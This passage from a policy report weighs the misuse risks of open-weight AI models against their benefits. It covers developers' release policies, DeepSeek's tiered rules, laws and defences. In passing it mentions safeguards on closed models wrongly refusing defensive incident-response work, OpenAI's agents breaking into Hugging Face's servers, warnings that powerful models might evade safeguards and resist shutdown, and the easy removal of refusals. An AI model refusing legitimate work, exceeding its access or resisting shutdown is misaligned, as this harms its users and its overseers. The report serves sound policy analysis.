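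These cases probably understate the use of open models, because nobody monitors a hacker who runs one at home. CrowdStrike could study the four groups from the summer only because all of them had left their systems open to the public. More careful criminals would be missing from the record, and they have the most reason to prefer a model that no company can monitor.

### When a hosted model is not a good substitute

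Hosted models are a poor substitute for open-weight models for attackers if the hosted models' safeguards work. This matters most in biology, where Anthropic has blocked whole areas of research, and in the most advanced hacking, where OpenAI limited access to Astra's full abilities.

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, expects this difference to affect where a disaster comes from. He co-wrote *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. It studies how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might lead to such an attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

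In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper defined a major event using roughly the same thresholds as California's SB 53. He predicted that a very large event would probably involve an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed model. He thinks there are credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now".

The prediction excludes only well-protected closed models, so it would be correct for most of the ways an attack could happen. It does imply that good safeguards on hosted models make a real difference, and an attack using a well-protected model would be evidence against it. Casper says that no known attack defeats the full set of state-of-the-art safeguards. That claim is stronger than the evidence from hacking suggests, but the man in Ethiopia used models from 2025, and companies have since tightened their controls.

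Casper admits there is more uncertainty about biological and chemical attacks because less of the research is open. The case for open release is therefore strongest for ordinary hacking, where hosted models have given hackers plenty of help, and weakest for biological weapons, where the possible death toll and the difference in safeguards between hosted and open models are both largest.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

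In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones. In July, AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Casper estimates that the gap in general abilities is about six months.

Release dates alone can make the gap between open-weight and closed models look smaller than it is. Moonshot released Kimi 2.5 in late January 2026, about two months after Claude Opus 4.5 and six weeks after GPT-5.2. Uren cites an independent evaluation in which it was competitive with them on structured cyber tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

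A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the best can manage tasks a little over half as long, and one seven months behind can manage tasks about a third as long.

The lag gives defenders time to use a closed model before attackers get an open one of similar strength. Casper expects an open-weight model to match the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027.

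Those months help only defenders who have access to the closed model and can install fixes quickly. In biology, six months helps much less, because developing, producing and giving a vaccine to enough people can take years.

The lag may also change. In November 2026, Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models, and that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. The Chinese government had just proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If other developers do the same, open-weight models could fall further behind in hacking while keeping up in everything else, at least until someone trains the missing skills back in.

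### Many releases that each add a little

The best substitute for a new open-weight model is often an earlier one, so a developer can show that its new model adds very little danger. OpenAI made such a comparison when it published gpt-oss. Transformer objected that the approach is "based on a moving target", and noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

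Suppose a rule lets developers publish any model that raises attackers' chance of success by no more than 5% over the best open-weight model already available. Fourteen successive releases, each at the 5% limit, would almost double that chance. At one release a month, this would take little more than a year.

Comparing every model with what was available on a fixed date, such as January 2025, would show the total increase in danger since then. But a developer could then fail the test because of what its competitors had already released, even if its own model added no danger.

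Who is making the decision therefore matters. A single company may be right that holding back its model would achieve little, because a rival will publish an equivalent next month. A government that sets rules for every developer in its country can't reason this way, because its decision covers a whole series of releases. But it can affect the total only if enough of the leading developers are within its reach or other governments cooperate.

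### Would open models kill 100,000 people a year?

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guessed that releasing them would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation.

He was comparing a world where developers publish models at this level with one where nobody does and hosted models have high-quality safeguards against helping with bioweapons. The figure therefore covers all such models together, not the marginal risk of a single release. The second model to reach this level would add much less risk than the first. Weaker safeguards on hosted models would also narrow the difference between the two worlds.

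Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. He thought open models would raise the yearly chance of one by "somewhat more than 0.1%". But a 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths comes to 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the chance would have to rise by about a third of a percentage point, or the average pandemic would have to kill about 100 million people. Greenblatt mentions that the worst pandemics could be far deadlier than most and that one attack might inspire others, but he doesn't show how these bring the total to 100,000.

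The table compares his figures with other estimates of how AI might increase biological risk. The others don't deal specifically with open weights.

| Estimate | Rise in yearly chance | Deaths per event | Added deaths per year, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's headline figure | "Somewhat more than" 0.1 percentage points | Not fixed | 100,000 |
| Greenblatt's two stated numbers, multiplied | 0.1 points | 30 million | 30,000 |
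| GovAI's full report | 0.85 points | About 1.4 million | 12,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 1.2 points | More than 100,000 | More than 1,200 |

The estimates differ mainly in the assumed death toll of one epidemic. Greenblatt estimates the smallest rise in probability in the table, so his high total depends on very deadly pandemics. If the probability rises by 1.2 percentage points, as the experts estimate, the average epidemic would have to kill about 8 million people to produce 100,000 deaths a year.

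Nobody knows whether any open-weight model has reached the level Greenblatt had in mind. In 2025, he thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3, with enough work to bring out its abilities, exceeded the thresholds in company policies. The laboratory trial later found little evidence that o3 and similar models help that much, but it is weaker evidence about newer models.

#### Objections to the estimate

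One reply to Greenblatt compared his figure with past deaths from epidemics. From 1900 to 2023, epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year. At today's population, that is about 2.4 million deaths a year, so another 100,000 would be an increase of only about 4%.

This makes the estimate seem less extraordinary but doesn't show whether it is right. The historical average consists almost entirely of natural diseases, and no terrorist has ever started a pandemic, so there is no historical rate of deliberate pandemics to compare it with. A small percentage also doesn't make the deaths acceptable, since 100,000 a year is a very large number for one technology to add.

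Another reader pointed out that terrorists could already do a lot of damage with few resources but rarely try to maximise it. Greenblatt agreed that this reduces the risk substantially. He still thought it was hard to rule out a few slightly competent attempts, which would be enough to justify probabilities as low as his. A third reader thought 0.1% was too low.

#### Why Greenblatt still favours openness, narrowly

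Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing weights were that large. But he concluded that releasing models at this level probably does more good than harm, because it could reduce the danger of AI systems taking control from humanity.

He expects open weights to help because safety researchers outside the big companies can examine and retrain the models, and because the public gets a clearer idea of what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, with perhaps 20% of humanity dying from takeover and other causes. That is 1.6 billion expected deaths. If the bioweapons risk lasted five years and caused 500,000 deaths, openness would have to reduce the 1.6 billion by only 0.03% to offset them.

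Someone who expects far fewer deaths from a takeover will reach a different conclusion. If the expected toll is 0.1% of humanity, or 8 million people, openness would have to reduce it by about 6%, which would be a large effect for research on published weights. People who share Greenblatt's view of bioweapons can therefore still disagree about open release.

One of Greenblatt's readers also questioned the benefit to research, saying that safety researchers had barely used the full versions of DeepSeek's large models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could publish only small models, which are less dangerous, and keep most of the benefit. Greenblatt replied that researchers would probably use larger models as the tools for running them improved.

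He described releasing dangerous models as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and said he would not campaign for or against it. He also expected his answer to change once models could substantially speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or help develop new biological weapons. His case for openness would also be weaker if safety researchers had better access to closed models.

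### What people gain from open weights

Most uses of open-weight models have nothing to do with weapons. After Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, technology companies defended open-weight models in an open letter dated 24 July 2026, which appears in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 70 companies signed it at first, and the later list has over 200 names, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI.

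The signatories argue that startups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without training one themselves or paying frontier prices for every task. A factory that sorts maintenance reports, for example, doesn't need the most powerful model. Companies can also adapt a model to their own data and move it to another supplier, so they depend less on any one provider.

Many of the signatories would profit from this. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and cloud companies rent out the computers. But Google and OpenAI also sell access to closed models, so the letter can't simply be an attack by competitors on companies that sell closed models.

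The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they oppose a ban, partly because defenders need models as good as the ones attackers use.

Hugging Face's experience in the same month supports that point. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, the company tried to work out what they had done. CBS News reports that the safeguards on advanced closed models, such as Claude Opus and Fable, blocked this work because they misclassified it as an attempted cyberattack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

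A provider could prevent this problem by giving security teams special access, but a team under attack can't wait days for approval. It can immediately use an open-weight model that is already on its computers. However, the case involves only one company, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also uses the episode to defend openness, though it names Claude, not OpenAI's agents, as the attacker.

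CrowdStrike, which reported the attacks that used DeepSeek's model, also signed the letter. It has called open models "a valuable defense tool" that companies already use to improve their security. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it could gain from better defensive tools, but it sees more attacks than most of the other signatories.

Open weights also benefit research, including the research that the debate over safeguards depends on. Outside researchers could show how easily a model's refusals can be removed only because they had weights to experiment on. With a hosted model, they can study its answers to their questions, but they usually can't inspect the network or retrain it freely. If every capable model were closed, the public would depend far more on companies' own accounts of their models' safety.

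Open weights can also spread power. If three companies ran every advanced model, they could decide what billions of people may ask, and a government could pressure all three at once. The Cato Institute worries that officials could control access to information this way. A published model keeps working for people whom a company or government would rather exclude, so it can help terrorists as well as dissidents.

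Open-weight models have a limited effect on who holds power, because only a few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. These organisations also decide whether to publish the next one, as Alibaba's decision about Qwen shows. Users keep the old weights but can't demand new ones. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, says more evidence is needed on how open models affect the balance of power in industry.

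### What Amodei thinks

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called the company the most prominent holdout. In a statement Anthropic published a few days after the letter, Amodei answered that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he described models without dangerous capabilities as a public good.

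His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. Open weights make no difference to that risk, since the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret. His second worry is that people will misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that models will pursue harmful aims of their own. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier here, because it is hard to add safeguards to them, monitor their use or withdraw them.

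Amodei pointed out that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would not reduce misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He heads Anthropic, which sells closed models, so he would benefit from rules that are harder for open models to meet, though the tests would apply to Anthropic too.

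He agreed with the letter about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, but defending against it would take years even in the best case.

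The letter's examples of defence come from software, where one repair can protect millions of computers, and Hugging Face's investigation was also a software case. We can't learn much from them about defending against an epidemic, when people who have never used a computer also need protection. The signatories could therefore be right about cybersecurity without contradicting Amodei's concern about biology.

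He thinks testing before release should settle whether a particular open model is too dangerous, but the review by Paskov and colleagues suggests that most open-model developers have published little such testing.

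## What can be done about dangerous models, before and after release?

A developer has the most control over a dangerous model before it publishes the weights. It can delay training, keep the weights private, remove the most dangerous abilities, or release the model in stages while other people look for problems. Governments can demand tests and disclosure, but only from developers they can punish, and they cannot retrieve files that people have already copied. After release, most of the remaining protection comes from measures that make an attack harder whichever model the attacker uses.

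### Waiting before training

The earliest option is to delay training the model. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

During a delay like this, the company has no dangerous model that could be stolen or leaked. Competitors can still train theirs, so the delay reduces the total danger only if the company uses the time well or its rivals slow down too. A developer that plans to publish weights gains more from waiting than Anthropic does, because it can't add most safeguards after release.

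### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published rules for deciding which of its future models people may download. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reported that the document, posted in the transparency section of DeepSeek's website, summarizes the company's policy on "systemic" risks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

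DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest existing ones and places it in one of three tiers. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company does this separately for each of the four risks. A model that trails its competitors overall could therefore still be in the top tier for hacking. The table follows the description in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

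| Tier | The model's ability in one risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below frontier hosted models | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval, and a written record showing a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines |

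The red lines are the levels of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The margin of safety is the distance between a red line and the risk that remains after safeguards.

The tiers are based on marginal risk, so a model's tier can change when other developers release better models. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best hosted model scores 75. A DeepSeek model that scores 65 is in L2. If a competitor then releases an open-weight model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs less scrutiny, although it is as good at hacking as before. Only the red lines set a fixed limit on the danger, and DeepSeek checks models against them only from L2 upwards.

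L3 may rarely apply. The best open-weight models have been roughly four to seven months behind the best hosted ones, so most of DeepSeek's models would probably fall into L1 or L2. But DeepSeek can't switch off another company's filters when it tests a hosted model for comparison. A hosted model that refuses dangerous questions will seem less capable than it is, which would push DeepSeek's own model into a higher tier.

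Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention no number of deaths or sum of money for its red lines. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news article, quotes DeepSeek as saying that the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. Without a figure or a probability, outsiders can't tell how much danger DeepSeek would accept or how large any safety margin is.

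#### Testing the model that people will actually download

DeepSeek tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and how well its safeguards work, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). It tests behaviour separately because a model that can deceive people may have no tendency to do so. This is useful for assessing the risk of losing control of a model, but much less useful for assessing misuse, since anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to behave differently.

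刘 reports that every model DeepSeek considers for open release must also be tested in all four areas without the filters that run on DeepSeek's servers. This is much more informative than testing the chatbot on DeepSeek's website. But attackers can also fine-tune a model. The Singapore Consensus considers it necessary to test what a model could do after hostile fine-tuning, and the press accounts don't mention any such tests of DeepSeek's models.

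DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model on its own servers and whether to publish the weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that approval for one doesn't count as approval for the other, so a model could earn money as a hosted service while its weights stay private. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can also postpone the release, switch to a different version or remove the dangerous ability.

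#### Who checks DeepSeek?

The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from departments such as management, security, law and product development. It can choose to invite outside experts. So most of the people who judge whether a risk is acceptable work for the company that would benefit from the release, and they keep their reasons in internal records. 刘 questions whether AI companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

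The conflict is clear in DeepSeek's case because openness is a large part of its appeal. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that let anyone use and modify it commercially. Companies could run it on their own machines, and cloud providers could offer it without DeepSeek's involvement. If DeepSeek offered only hosted models, customers who need to keep confidential data in-house couldn't use them. Both these customers and attackers could switch to open-weight models from Alibaba or Moonshot.

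DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, and its policy did not withdraw or close any existing model. The policy is still a significant change for a company that released v3.2 a year earlier without mentioning any safety tests. The Bulgarian article cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies, or about 31, came with published safety results.

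Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* describes an earlier policy in which Meta set limits on systems that could help with cyberattacks or biological warfare. Meta was concerned about a catastrophic outcome that "cannot be mitigated in [a] proposed deployment context". This test suits hosted models better than open ones, because a company can describe how it will run a hosted model, but once it publishes the weights, each person who downloads them chooses the context.

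### Removing abilities or publishing smaller models

Other Chinese developers also became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. Bloomberg reported in November that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models, and that Alibaba had kept the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model private. According to the Bulgarian article, Alibaba also reduced its models' cyber abilities.

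Alibaba continued to publish smaller models. On 4 December, TechNode reported the release of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which, judging by its name, has about 35 billion weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 80 times as many. Publishing only smaller models lets universities and businesses keep many benefits of openness, and these models are usually less capable of doing harm. But small models keep improving, and they need so little hardware that almost anyone can run them.

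Removing an ability from a large model leaves the model useful for most other work, as long as the removal doesn't damage related skills. Removal is less permanent than withholding the weights, because an attacker can try to train the ability back in.

Removing a model's cyber abilities also makes it less useful to defenders, because a company that wants to check its own network needs a model that can find ways to break in. A criminal group that expects to make millions can afford to restore the missing skills, while a small company's IT department probably won't try. The removal could therefore hurt some defenders more than the attackers it was meant to stop, unless the developer gives vetted security teams access to the full model.

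### Releasing a model in stages

Z.AI offered GLM-5.3 as a hosted model before it published the weights. IT之家 reports that DeepSeek will consider a staged release for models in its L2 tier.

During the hosted stage, many people can use the model while the developer can still correct mistakes. If users and testers have a 20% chance each month of discovering a particular hidden danger, they have about a 50% chance of finding it within three months and about a 75% chance within six. The developer can then fix the problem or cancel the release of the weights. Users and testers will find more dangers if the developer waits longer, but they will find fewer new ones each month.

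Staged release also gives defenders a head start. A browser company can use the hosted model to fix flaws in its browser before anyone can run a copy of the model without safeguards. This doesn't help with dangers that take years to defend against, such as a new disease.

Staged release works only while the developer controls the weights and nobody else publishes a similar model. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with a small version in February and ending with the largest in November. By August, two graduate students had published their own copy of the largest version. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later. Letting outsiders use a hosted model is therefore much safer than giving them the files, even if they promise not to share them.

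Özcan and colleagues propose a more formal version of the same idea, with several levels of openness. Before moving to a more open level, a developer would have to demonstrate that the model is safe in its particular context, rather than rely on habit or a general belief in openness.

This shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which makes sense for an irreversible step. But a developer can't prove that a model has no hidden dangers, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. If the tests are expensive, a large company could pay for them more easily than a university. Exempting models that are clearly weaker than those already available, as DeepSeek's L1 tier partly does, would spare most small developers the cost.

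### How laws treat open weights

#### California and New York

California's SB 53 has no exception for open-weight models. The law defines deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify or copy, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. Large developers must then follow their published safety framework and release a report on the model. SB 53 does not forbid them from publishing a model that their own tests show to be dangerous.

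The duty to report incidents also works less well for open weights. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, but it may never find out what people have done with downloaded copies. Theft of the weights, which is one type of incident, can't happen once the developer has released them.

SB 53 covers only models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Training methods keep getting more efficient, so a later model could fall below this limit and be just as dangerous as one above it. A distilled copy of a large model might also fall outside the law.

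New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act treats some open models more leniently. If a developer publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, it doesn't have to prepare certain technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A licence that restricts who may use the model, or for what purpose, generally doesn't qualify for the exemption.

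The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of California's limit. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

The European Commission can fine developers and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An order to withdraw a hosted model can end access to it within hours. For an open-weight model, the order can stop new downloads from the developer's page and discourage European companies from using the model, but existing copies will still work.

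The law is also hard to apply to people who change a model after release. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on the duties of a new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The threshold protects hobbyists and small companies from rules written for large developers, but it also means the person who makes a model dangerous may have no duties under this part of the law.

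#### China

Chinese regulation has so far mostly covered public online services within China, according to the Bulgarian article. Companies that published weights on international platforms treated the weights as research tools.

A national standards committee has nevertheless warned about the risks. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, noted that small, efficient open models had made AI systems much easier to deploy. People's Daily Online's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* quotes its warning that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework also mentions systems that look up documents while they answer, a problem that filtering a model's training data can't solve. Version 3.0, from September 2026, warned that the most powerful models might get around their safeguards and resist being shut down.

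The export ban that the Chinese government proposed in the autumn could have a more direct effect. It concerns AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If officials treated posting a file for anyone to download as exporting it, Chinese companies could no longer freely publish open-weight models with strong hacking abilities. A ban limited to attacks on infrastructure would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology.

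### Why one country's rules don't bind another's developers

People can copy weights across a border in minutes, and developers in several countries can produce capable models. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, many Chinese companies first built their language models on Llama, which Meta had published in the United States. Chinese open-weight models have since spread around the world.

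*Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and American security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable models with open weights. If the United States banned its own companies from publishing weights, attackers could still use the Chinese models. American researchers and businesses would lose domestic open-weight models and might depend more on Chinese ones, which *Red Lines* describes as a serious and growing threat to national security.

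A government can influence a foreign developer that has staff, property or customers in the government's own country. The EU's law applies to any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever it is based. A Chinese company with many European customers would have good reason to comply. A company with no staff, property or customers in Europe could ignore a fine, and Europeans could still download its model from a website hosted elsewhere.

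Governments can also test foreign models after release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, evaluated several of DeepSeek's models in 2025. Officials can use the results of such tests to warn businesses about security flaws and to track how quickly foreign models are improving.

The Chinese government has much more influence over Chinese developers than the US government or the EU does. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that it could stop companies from publishing weights, and must therefore have considered the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 an acceptable risk. The second claim doesn't quite follow from the first, because officials may not have studied the models closely before release or had a procedure for deciding whether to allow it.

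Openness also benefits China, because it puts Chinese technology into products around the world. In July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to take a "historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that he also warned about the way AI was advancing. A ban on all open weights therefore seems unlikely, but narrower limits on hacking or weapons would fit both parts of his speech.

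A government that can't train a frontier model may resist restrictions because it wants a model it can run on its own computers, so that neither an American company nor the Chinese state can switch it off. Such a government would be more likely to accept rules for the most dangerous models if it could still get good ones for schools, hospitals and public services.

### Where export controls can work

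Export controls restrict what companies may sell or send abroad. American controls generally don't apply to information that is already public, so they are a poor tool for controlling open weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule on exporting the weights of the most advanced models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

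To control open weights, a government would have to stop the developer from publishing them. In the United States, that would raise questions about free speech as well as trade.

Advanced AI chips are easier to control than model weights because they are physical objects, only a few companies can make them, and a developer needs thousands of them to train a frontier model. The United States began restricting sales of these chips to China in October 2022. A shortage of chips can delay a dangerous model, whether or not its developer intends to publish the weights.

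Transformer argued that DeepSeek's apparent lack of safety testing in 2025 strengthened the case for these controls, because the United States should do all it can to stop China's AI development if China can't be trusted to act responsibly. DeepSeek's new policy weakens that argument somewhat, if the company follows it.

Chip controls also affect harmless projects, since a chip can train a medical model as easily as a dangerous one, and they give China a reason to develop its own chips. In December 2026, the Chinese company MiniMax launched a flagship model that supports domestic chips, according to TechNode. This means that users could run a finished model with less American hardware, though it doesn't show that a company could train a frontier model on domestic chips. Controls on new chips also do nothing about models that people have already downloaded.

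### After the weights are public

A developer that discovers a danger after release can take down its own page for the model, publish a safer version and warn users. Platforms such as Hugging Face can remove copies, as well as versions altered to no longer refuse harmful requests. Removal makes the model harder for a casual searcher to find, but a determined person can get it from another site or from someone who already has it.

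Cloud companies offer one more way to control large models, because few people own enough hardware to run them. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights takes up half a byte, the model needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory, or about 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most individuals would have to rent these chips from a cloud company, which could check customers' identities, watch for signs of attacks and close accounts.

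A model with 35 billion weights would need less than 18 gigabytes at the same precision, and could run on a single high-end gaming graphics card. Cloud checks would not stop anyone from running it this way. They would also miss governments and criminal groups that own enough hardware or use stolen computers.

Many customers choose open-weight models because they don't want another company to read their data. A cloud provider can check who is renting its chips without reading what they run on them, which respects privacy but catches less misuse. Providers could reasonably start with identity checks for very large rentals, and look at the content only when they have a specific reason for suspicion.

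### Defences that work against any model

Getting information from a model is only one step towards a biological attack, and defenders have another chance to stop the attacker at each later step. An effective barrier at any of these later steps reduces the danger whether the information came from an open-weight model, a hosted model or a textbook.

In the hypothetical six-stage attack, a model that supplied all the information raised the chance of success from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 1,000. If a new check on suppliers stopped 80% of the attackers who got that far, the chance would fall to 1 in 5,000, which would undo most of the increase. A second, independent check that stopped half of the rest would lower it to 1 in 10,000, which is less than the chance before AI.

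Real defences aren't fully independent, because someone clever enough to get past one check is more likely to get past another. Their combined protection against the most capable attackers would therefore be weaker than the example suggests.

#### Screening orders for DNA

Many companies that sell custom synthetic DNA to researchers compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. They may also check that the customer works for a real laboratory. If an order matches a dangerous sequence, an expert reviews it and can refuse to fill it.

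Screening stops people who have no legitimate reason to buy the material, even if they have good instructions from an AI model or another source. However, if screening is voluntary, an attacker can look for a company that doesn't do it. A national law covering every supplier would narrow this gap, but it would still need international cooperation because customers can order from abroad.

AI also makes the comparison harder, because a design tool may suggest a sequence that does the same job as a known toxin but doesn't closely resemble it. Suppliers therefore have to update their methods as these tools improve, and check what a sequence might do as well as what it resembles.

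Screening synthetic DNA orders burdens suppliers and researchers. Vaccine laboratories need to study dangerous viruses, and false alarms can delay their work. Registering known laboratories in advance would reduce the delays, though screeners would still have to watch for someone misusing a laboratory's account. Screening also can't stop an attacker who already has the biological material or who uses an agent that doesn't require synthetic DNA.

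#### Detecting an outbreak early

Detecting a biological attack early can greatly reduce the number of deaths, though it doesn't prevent the attack. Health authorities can look for unusual clusters of illness and test samples from hospitals, airports or sewage for unfamiliar pathogens.

The hypothetical infection that doubled every round killed about 13,000 people after 16 rounds. Stopping it two rounds earlier would have reduced the toll to about 3,300. This calculation is the same whether the outbreak came from an attacker with an open-weight model, a laboratory accident or nature, so a system for stopping outbreaks early would be worth having even if fears about AI turned out to be exaggerated.

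Detection helps only if it leads to action. A city that notices a new disease early still needs protective equipment, hospital beds and a way to slow the spread until a vaccine arrives. Authorities also have to decide how to respond to uncertain signals. They lose the advantage of early warning if they wait until they are certain, but people will stop cooperating if schools close after every false alarm. Authorities have less time to reduce the harm from a biological agent that doesn't spread between people, because the attack may already have infected most of its victims by the time they detect it.

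#### Repairing software and preparing for failure

Software repairs protect only the computers they are installed on. If automatic updates cut the share of users who hadn't updated from 30% to 10%, a randomly chosen flaw in the invented program with 100 flaws would work on 19% of computers instead of 37%. That would nearly halve the number of computers an attacker could successfully attack, without any change to the available models.

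Hospitals, water companies and power stations can't always install updates immediately, but they can separate the most important machines from the office network, keep backups that an intruder can't reach, and practise running essential equipment by hand. These measures won't keep every attacker out, but they shorten the interruption, and its length affects the number of deaths most.

Such preparations cost money every year, even when no attack happens, and small public utilities have the least to spare. A government that allows more capable open-weight models to be released could offer those utilities money and technical help beforehand. If open-weight developers stay as far behind as they were in 2026, it would have about four to seven months to do so, which is enough time to make urgent repairs but not to replace most old industrial equipment.
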